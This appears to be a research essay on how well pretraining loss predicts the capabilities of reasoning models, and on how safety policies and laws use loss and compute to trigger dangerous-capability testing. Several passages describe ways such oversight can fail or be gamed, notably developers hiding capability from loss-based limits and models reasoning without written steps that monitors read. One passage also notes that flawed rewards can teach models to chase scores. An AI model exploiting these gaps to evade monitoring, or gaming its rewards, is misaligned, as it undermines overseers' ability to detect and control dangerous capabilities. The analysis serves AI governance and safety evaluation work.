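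The reply seems right that the 10,000 figure is too uncertain to use in forecasts. It doesn't undermine Ord's point about longer answers, which matters more for interpreting a score. A reasoning model's result means little without knowing how many tokens it used.

### RL's share of training compute

Ord suggests that RL used 1% of the compute for o1, but its share is probably larger now. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

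Growth at that pace can't have lasted. Even tenfold growth every five months would multiply RL compute by about 63,000 in two years. Starting from 1% of a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a model would now use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for RL alone. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs for training, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

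McCandlish's figure doesn't separate pretraining compute from RL compute, so RL could now account for a tenth of the total or most of it. This also makes the published losses harder to interpret, because a rise in capability at constant loss could come from much more RL or from better RL methods.

### Trends in loss and capability since 2022

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

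The capability index began rising faster in September 2024, while OpenAI's loss kept falling at its earlier rate for about 17 more months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The measurements have some problems. GPT-4o uses a different tokeniser from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokens are longer, the loss per token would understate progress. This shouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, assuming all three use the same tokeniser. OpenAI also measures loss on its own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Ord suspects that the sudden change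 in 2026 is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser. The result, 0.819, was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

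In 2026, loss and capability have improved together. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Lower loss may well have contributed in both cases. But RL methods, RL compute and run-time compute have probably changed over the same months, and quantities that improve with time will be correlated whether or not one causes another.

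*nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Many people attribute this later change to AI agents helping with research, but large-scale reasoning RL, which Anthropic may have adopted later, could also have caused it. Either could explain faster progress at about that time, so the scores and their timing alone don't settle the cause.

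### Open-weight reasoning models

Developers of open-weight models publish the network, so anyone with enough hardware can measure its loss. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a formula that predicts the capability index from the loss and the release date.

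The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same base-model loss, it predicts a gain of 6.9 points for each later year of release (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that improvement (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) didn't require lower loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or other material, so OpenAI's choice of code seems less worrying.

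The other half of the improvement was presumably associated with lower loss. That is modest evidence against claim B for models from different developers, where the claim seemed most plausible. However, the 90% figure reflects loss and release date together, so it doesn't show how well loss alone would rank the models. Release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed, including RL, longer answers and training on the outputs of stronger models. Because all 19 are reasoning models, the estimate leaves out the initial jump from chat models to reasoning models, which was 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1.

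### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Pretraining loss seems to be more informative about a model's ability to work out part of a problem inside the network, without writing any intermediate steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models are better at this when their base model has lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture help too.

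Epoch AI's reply to Ord mentions a similar trend, in which the reasoning that models can do in a single pass through the network (the computation behind one token) appears to be growing exponentially. RL doesn't seem to be driving this growth. RL can teach a model to use thousands of passes productively, while better pretraining increases what it can do in each one. A test that allows unlimited written reasoning measures both abilities together, because a model can make up for doing less in each pass by using more passes. The same model's score without written reasoning should therefore follow pretraining loss more closely.

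## How company policies and laws use loss and compute to monitor capability

Thorough testing for dangerous skills can take a team of experts about a month, so a developer can't repeat it for every checkpoint. The developer needs a quicker way to tell whether a new model differs enough from the last one tested to need testing again. Under early company policies, developers planned to judge this partly from pretraining, and current laws use the amount of training compute.

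### Effective compute in Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to strengthen its safeguards. Full testing was due when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one, which meant either of two things:

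- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by an amount worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose that under an old training recipe, each doubling of compute lowers the loss on a set of science and coding texts by 0.05 nats. A new model uses twice the compute and a better recipe, and its loss is 0.10 nats lower. The old recipe would have needed two doublings to lower the loss that much, so effective compute has risen fourfold and full testing is due, even though raw compute only doubled.

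Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining by measuring loss on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds. The choice of weights can determine whether a test is due. If the 0.10-nat drop in loss is an equal average of a 0.16 drop on code and a 0.04 drop on science, then giving science two-thirds of the weight cuts the average to 0.08 nats. That corresponds to only a threefold rise in effective compute, which is too small to require a test. Anthropic called the method an open research question in its policy.

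Anthropic measured post-training in calendar time because it had no metric for post-training's effects. This could miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's releases show. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and an early version of o1 four months later. The two models have about the same pretraining loss, so a measure of effective compute based on loss would have shown almost no change, and four months would have been too short to reach Anthropic's six-month threshold for post-training.

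o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with roughly ten times the pretraining compute, and at that rate o1's gain corresponds to a 35-fold increase in compute. Effective compute therefore either stayed the same from GPT-4o to o1 or rose 35-fold, depending on whether one measures the base model's loss or the finished model's test scores. Anthropic's wording allowed both readings, because the trigger referred to automated tests but the definition of effective compute referred to a pretrained model.

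The policy also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, Anthropic would not train another model with the same or greater effective compute, and it would monitor models during pretraining to enforce this. A check based on loss would work well if the new model and the restricted model later got the same RL. But a new base model with slightly higher loss could pass the check and then become more capable than the restricted model through better RL.

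### How often the triggers would fire

Other companies adopted similar rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

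How often such triggers fire depends on the pace of development. A later Anthropic policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. The table applies that growth rate to each company's first policy.

| Company | Rise in effective compute that triggers tests | Time to reach it at ninefold growth a year | Calendar limit |
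|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2x | 3.8 months | None |
| Anthropic | 4x | 7.6 months | 3 months, later 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | 9.8 months | 3 months |

At this pace, Anthropic and Google DeepMind always reach the calendar limit before the compute trigger, which would matter only if progress sped up or one model was an unusually large jump. The calendar limit, a crude allowance for post-training, would therefore prompt most evaluations.

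The calendar limit also caused problems. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it once finished its tests three days late and later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling and asking the model to reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look much weaker than it is.

Anthropic's first policy also required a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that tests would trigger an alarm well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. This is hard partly because scores can stay at chance and then start to rise without warning, as Du and colleagues found with exam questions.

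OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger in April 2025. Its revised framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold figure with regular tests and alert thresholds, which should flag a model before its capabilities become dangerous.

### What replaced the trigger at Anthropic

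Anthropic removed its own trigger in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), where the fourfold figure appears only in the history of past changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the new design. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, it must publish an analysis in two situations:

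- when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed
- within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly". This lets Anthropic take gains from RL into account, and a model can now be scrutinized even if its pretraining loss hasn't changed. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has applied the rule properly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy removes some of those consequences, but its vaguer trigger also makes it easier to put off an unwelcome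 conclusion.

Anthropic's policy still mentions effective compute in a footnote about its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if it sees or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. According to the footnote, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year, because two years of growth at the old rate multiply (9 × 9). Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold growth would conclude far too early that the threshold had been crossed.

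This threshold counts improvements from post-training, which pretraining loss would not capture. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Compute thresholds in law

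Compute works well as a legal threshold because companies can't easily dispute it. A developer can estimate it from hardware plans before training starts, and it doesn't depend on the choice of test text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs in total. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

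Both laws count the compute used in post-training. SB 53 adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. The AI Act counts compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. For example, a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ of RL would exceed the EU threshold, although neither stage would alone.

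Total training compute doesn't measure how much each operation improves a model. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could get another 10% for RL, which is probably more than o1 needed. It could then improve as much as o1 did, and its total of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would still be below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

The gap is wider when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the second company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so another company could have applied it to DeepSeek's base model and made the same large gains without reaching the threshold.

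Fixed thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If the compute figures that IT之家 reports for the Claude models of 2026 include RL, most of those models are not frontier models under California's definition, even though Anthropic is one of the leading developers. (The law could still cover Anthropic because of its larger models.)

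The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

A threshold based on effective compute would automatically account for efficiency gains. But regulators would first have to agree on how to measure a model's performance, which they don't need to do if the threshold is a number of operations.

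### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers use loss to pace their progress. Pachocki wants them to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to pass a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

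Pachocki mainly argues that loss has remained a useful measure while successive benchmarks became too easy. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models with a loss below 0.8.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a reasonable argument for caution at that point. It also means that loss is a limited warning, since a safety team can infer from a low loss that new capabilities are likely, but not which ones to test for.

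Loss has a clear advantage over raw compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz makes this point, reasoning that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan welcomes the data but doubts that loss can be the only limit. A limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5's base model had more potential, as the chess experiments would suggest. But a safety limit also has to stop a model that is already dangerous.

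Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to put more effort into RL. Kaplan worries about this because flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Companies could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods, then progress faster once it was lifted.

Companies could game a limit on loss too, but unlike on a benchmark, they would want the model to look worse than it is. If the test text were code, a company could keep code out of pretraining so that the loss stayed high, then add it in a later stage and call that stage post-training. OpenAI acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between pretraining and post-training.

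Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that loss is hard to compare across companies. An independent body could test every company's base model on the same data, much as Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's data, but it would have to keep the test text secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

### Misreading a chat model's perplexity

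Base-model loss misses gains from RL. Perplexity measured on the deployed model can mislead even more, because it can make a model look less capable after tuning. The Llama 2 perplexities that Tjuatja and Neubig measured show how large this error can be.

| Model | Perplexity per word | Loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 8.77 | 2.171 |
| 7B base | 9.86 | 2.289 |
| 7B chat | 13.91 | 2.633 |

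Suppose an analyst assumes that loss falls in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute rises, and uses the two base models to find the slope:

1. Meta trained both base models on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one used about 13/7, or 1.86, times as much compute.
2. That increase lowered the loss by 0.117 nats.
3. Chat tuning raised the 7B model's loss by 0.344 nats, which is 2.94 times as much.
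4. The chat model therefore appears to have had 1.86^2.94, or 6.2, times less training compute than its own base model. With the models' exact sizes instead of the rounded ones, the answer is about 7.

The assumption is rough because only two points determine the line, and the calculation extends it three times as far in the other direction. Loss usually rises faster as compute shrinks, so a realistic curve would probably give a smaller factor. But the chat model would rank below its base model on any curve where loss falls as compute increases.

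An error this large could hide a fourfold increase in effective compute. The 7B base model has a perplexity of 9.86. On the same line, a successor with four times the effective compute would have a perplexity of about 7.6 before tuning. If chat tuning again added 0.344 nats to the loss, its perplexity would rise to about 10.7, and an analyst who compared that with the old base model's would conclude that the new model was weaker.

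Comparing one chat model with another would solve this if tuning always raised loss by the same amount. In the Qwen3 family, however, the rise on Wikipedia articles varied from 0.33 to 0.58 nats. On the Llama 2 line, a difference of 0.25 nats corresponds to nearly a fourfold change in compute, about the size of Anthropic's old trigger. (The Qwen3 figures are per token and the Llama 2 figures per word, so this is only a rough comparison.)

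Anthropic's plan avoided this mistake by measuring effective compute during pretraining. Outsiders are more likely to make it, because the tuned model is often the only one they can use.

### What outsiders can measure

For many commercial models, outsiders can't calculate perplexity. They would need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text they supply, and most interfaces don't return those probabilities. In 2025, Anthropic's public interface returned no token probabilities. OpenAI's returned them for some models, but only for tokens the model generated and up to 20 alternatives at each position.

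An outsider could try to work around this by giving the model an article one token at a time and checking whether the real next token appears among the 20 alternatives. A 1,000-token article would take about 1,000 requests. The method also fails on the most surprising tokens, which contribute most to the loss. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats but would rarely make the list. Even if the method worked, it would measure the deployed model's perplexity rather than the base model's loss.

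Open-weight models are much easier to check, as long as the developer also publishes the base model. For closed models, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose, such as the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Outside evaluators sometimes see more but can't always publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

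### Why loss is still worth tracking

The strongest practical argument for using loss is that measuring it takes very little compute. Scoring a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, measuring loss on 10 million tokens therefore takes about one three-millionth of the training compute. A developer could do this every day of a training run with almost no increase in total compute.

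Loss is also precise enough to show small changes. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the real error is larger, but a large and varied test set can still keep it small. If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question exam, its score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The exam also stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas loss can keep falling until it reaches the unpredictability of the text.

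A developer can also measure loss months before it has a finished model to test. If loss is falling faster than expected, the developer can book expert testers, improve security or stop the run before RL has made the model more capable. If the training recipe stays fixed, it could use a scaling law like the one from the chess experiments to estimate what RL will add, though that law was much less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it.

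Loss is useful for deciding which models to test first. A large fall in loss on risk-relevant text justifies starting full testing early, even though a false alarm could waste perhaps a month of testers' time. But unchanged loss is a poor reason to skip testing, because RL can make the same base model far more capable. A developer that relies on loss should therefore also test after major post-training changes, such as a new RL method or a large increase in RL compute, rather than waiting six months.

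## Tests of other predictors of capability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what RL adds to a model, so developers and evaluators need other ways to judge what a tuned model can do. Some methods forecast its capabilities before RL starts or from the early stages of RL. Others test the tuned model directly, which involves less guesswork but gives developers and evaluators less advance warning of what it can do.

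### Loss on worked solutions and pass@k

Developers often run SFT before RL and continue with whichever SFT model scores best. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this picks the model that performs best after RL. They fine-tuned many versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked mathematics solutions, varying which solutions each version saw, how many, and how many times. They then trained the versions with GRPO and averaged each one's accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

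High scores after SFT often didn't lead to better results after RL. Training for eight passes over the same solutions gave higher SFT scores than two passes, but worse results after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but RL then improved them less. With Qwen3, SFT raised scores substantially but didn't improve the results after RL.

The SFT model's loss on held-out solutions from the same dataset and its pass@64 were both much better predictors. The table covers models that differ in the number of solutions and passes. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a fitted line explained among models left out of the fit.

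| Measured after SFT | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Mistral | R², Llama | R², Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

A loss can predict the result of RL very well, but it has to be measured after SFT and on worked solutions rather than web pages.

A model's score and its loss can both rise, as an invented example shows. Suppose every problem has one right approach and one wrong one. After a little SFT, a model gives the right approach a probability of 0.5 on every problem. After many more passes, it gives the right approach a probability of 0.99 on 60% of the problems and 0.01 on the rest.

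| | pass@1 | Loss (nats) | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little SFT | 50% | 0.69 | almost 100% |
| Many passes | 60% | 1.85 | 79% |

The overtrained model has the higher pass@1, but on 40% of the problems it now almost never samples the right approach, so RL will rarely have a correct attempt to reinforce there. This is visible in both the loss and pass@64.

The loss can't compare models trained on different sets of solutions, because each set has its own held-out text. Pass@64 can, and in that comparison its rank correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, against about 0.7 for pass@1. But pass@64 takes far more compute than the loss, and Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to estimate it. It also requires a way to check answers, which may not exist for a skill such as planning a laboratory procedure. The loss requires only access to the model's probabilities and some expert-written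 solutions.

The study covers only mathematics and GRPO, and it compares models that share a base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggests using pass@k in a similar way on pretraining checkpoints, as a quick test of whether RL is likely to help.

### Ranking models from different developers

Perplexity on Wikipedia ranked the tuned Qwen3 models correctly, but those models came from one developer and differed mainly in size. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, using 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy on six difficult benchmarks. Differences between tokenisers could explain part of this weak correlation, but the result is good evidence for claim A when the models come from different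 developers.

Switching to reasoning text wasn't enough to fix the problem. One existing method measures loss on a stronger model's reasoning and gives more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned higher probability, but it reached only 0.33.

Patel and colleagues also ran each model over solutions written by stronger models, but recorded 80 statistics about its predictions. One is how often the model's most likely token matches the token the stronger model wrote, with more weight on rare words. A weighted combination of all 80 reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the weights.

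That figure may make the method look better than it is. The team fitted the weights to the scores of a random 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then tested the ranking of all 18 models on the other two. A model that does well on one reasoning benchmark usually does well on another, so the weights may partly reflect which models are strong. The best single statistic, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54.

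The statistics can also track a model during training. A curve fitted to early post-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B predicted later values up to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of about 4% of the statistic's range. Like loss, the method requires token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to most closed models.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Chen and colleagues propose a way to choose a checkpoint for its coverage without a checker. Since nobody knows the true probabilities that the coverage profile requires, their tournament uses the probabilities from rival checkpoints instead:

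1. Collect held-out prompts with responses, and choose a threshold N.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, find the share of responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability.
3. Score each checkpoint by its worst result against any rival.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest score.

In the simplified graph task from earlier, 90% of the graphs follow one rule and 10% follow the opposite rule. An early checkpoint gives each of two paths a probability of 0.5, while a later one gives 0.9 to the common path and 0.1 to the rare one. With N = 4, the early checkpoint scores 0 because the later one never gives a response more than 1.8 times the early one's probability. The later checkpoint scores 0.1 because, on the 10% of graphs where the rare path is right, the early checkpoint gives that path five times the later one's probability. The early checkpoint wins the tournament,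 though the later one has the lower average loss.

Chen and colleagues prove that the tournament winner's coverage is close to that of the best candidate, although the winner may need more samples to achieve it. In their full graph experiment, the tournament chose a checkpoint with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence. They didn't run RL on the chosen checkpoints, so the tournament's value for predicting RL results is still inferred from theory.

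The method has two weaknesses that could matter in practice. The tournament only compares the candidates with each other, so it can't detect rare solutions that every checkpoint misses. Small differences per token also multiply, so the probabilities that two similar checkpoints assign to a long solution can differ by a factor far larger than any practical N.

### Extending the curve of an RL run

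Once RL has started, its early results can help predict the rest of the run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the score R after an amount of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling it approaches during the run. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

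They held out 1,000 problems from the RL training set and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours continued to fit the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run gave an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

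Different recipes had different ceilings even on the same base model. For example, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, which no measurement of the base model alone could have predicted. Some recipes also led early in training and then levelled off at a lower score, so anyone choosing by early scores would have picked the wrong one.

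Early forecasts are unreliable. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)ᴮ, so a high ceiling with slow progress looks almost the same as a low ceiling with fast progress. The table shows two invented runs that both start at 20%, with B = 1.

| Ceiling | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Score after 1,000 GPU-hours | Score after 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10,000 | 23.6% | 56% |
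| 100% | 20,000 | 23.8% | 87% |

Shen and colleagues make the same point, that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run has begun to level off.

The forecasts that held were also for problems similar to the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B and used them to forecast results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable on mathematics but much less so on coding and planning. The best type of curve also varied. A run trained only on mathematics kept improving linearly with the logarithm of compute, while a run that included some coding problems levelled off.

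This is a serious limitation for capability monitoring, because the dangerous skill may not be one the developer is training. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on the same mathematics problems changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A developer would therefore have to test the dangerous skill itself at several points during RL.

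### Using models that someone has already tuned

If a developer has tuned a base model before, the earlier result may help predict the next one. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, tuned by many groups. Duan tried to predict how much the pass rate would rise on each competition problem that the base model solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts.

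Part of each gain is specific to one run or due to chance, so even an ideal predictor couldn't reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the limit, Duan split the runs into halves and measured how well the average gains in one half matched those in the other. The limit for predicting the average gain was about 0.9 for both base models, so independent runs largely improved on the same problems.

The next table shows how well different signals predicted the gains of a single new run, which are harder to predict than the average.

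| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one existing tuned model | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| A larger related model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All signals available beforehand | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The comparison favors the existing tuned model because its gains and the new run's gains both subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate. If that estimate is too low by chance, both gains look too large, which makes them agree more. With separate estimates, the correlations for the existing model fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The existing model was still a better predictor than the others, but by a smaller margin.

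These results don't contradict the success of pass@64, because Kang and colleagues predicted a model's final average score, while Duan predicted gains on individual difficult problems. In Duan's study, too, final accuracy was much easier to predict than gains. Signals available beforehand captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains. A developer monitoring a model may therefore forecast its general level fairly well and still not know which of the tasks it now fails will become possible.

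The method also requires an existing tuned version of the same base model, because gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25, too low for one to predict the other well. A company that has just pretrained a new model has no tuned version yet.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use existing tuned models to approximate the model that RL would produce on a new reward, without running the RL. The method relies on the optimal model under a KL penalty, for which ln(π⋆/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose one model was tuned on reward r₁ and another on r₂, with the same β, and the new reward is 2r₁ + 3r₂. Adding twice the first model's log-ratio to three times the second's gives the log-ratio of the new optimum, up to a constant. The calculation is exact only if the tuned models are optimal and the new reward is a weighted sum of their rewards, but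 the researchers found that models trained on other rewards are often close to such combinations of existing models.

### Testing the separate skills a solution needs

A base model might never solve a whole problem even though it can do every step. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring both abilities before RL. Full-solution support is the chance of a complete solution within a feasible number of samples, which is essentially pass@k. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the hardest step when given that step alone.

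The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Each problem combines two to four operations. Qu gave three small models different amounts of SFT on the separate operations and on combinations, then trained all three with the same RL. Each pair of figures in the table shows pass@64 before RL and pass@1 afterwards.

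| SFT before RL | Accuracy on G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0% to 1% | 3% → 17% | 9% → 40% | 2% → 23% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% | 18% → 45% | 7% → 31% | 63% → 98% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100% | 89% → 99% | 53% → 87% | 99% → 99% |

Skill at the separate operations poorly predicted whether a model would improve with RL. Two models that had mastered both operations learned nothing from RL, while models that failed operation G when tested on it alone improved if they sometimes solved whole problems. Qu acknowledges that skill at the separate operations (primitive coverage) hasn't yet been shown to improve predictions based on whether a model sometimes solves whole problems (full-solution support).

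Pass@64 also failed to predict one case. Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems before RL but 48% of them afterwards. Its logs showed that it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to work.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes a measure that would include such rare successes. It is the expected number of groups of attempts during an RL run that include at least one success using the new behaviour. In a toy environment, RL discovered the behaviour when this number was above a threshold and reinforced old behaviours when it was below.

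The difference from pass@k could be large in a long training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 330,000 groups of 16 answers. If a new approach worked once in 10,000 attempts on every problem and RL never changed that rate, about 530 groups would contain a success, even though the base model's pass@256 would be only 2.5%. But the toy experiments used only GRPO, and their fitted formula failed for model sizes and learning rates outside the range tested, so the threshold for a real model is unknown.

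### Benchmark indices and time horizons

Testing the tuned model directly avoids having to predict what RL will do. Combined indices, such as Epoch AI's, do this with many benchmarks. Epoch's index fits an S-shaped curve to the known scores by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. This can put models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

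An index gives little information about differences between models that score near 100% on all its benchmarks. Suppose a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. On the same curve, models four and five units above the difficulty score 98.2% and 99.3%. On a 200-question test, each of those two scores has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. The index therefore needs new, harder benchmarks as models improve.

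METR measures time horizons instead, which are easier to interpret. It times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model succeeds half the time.

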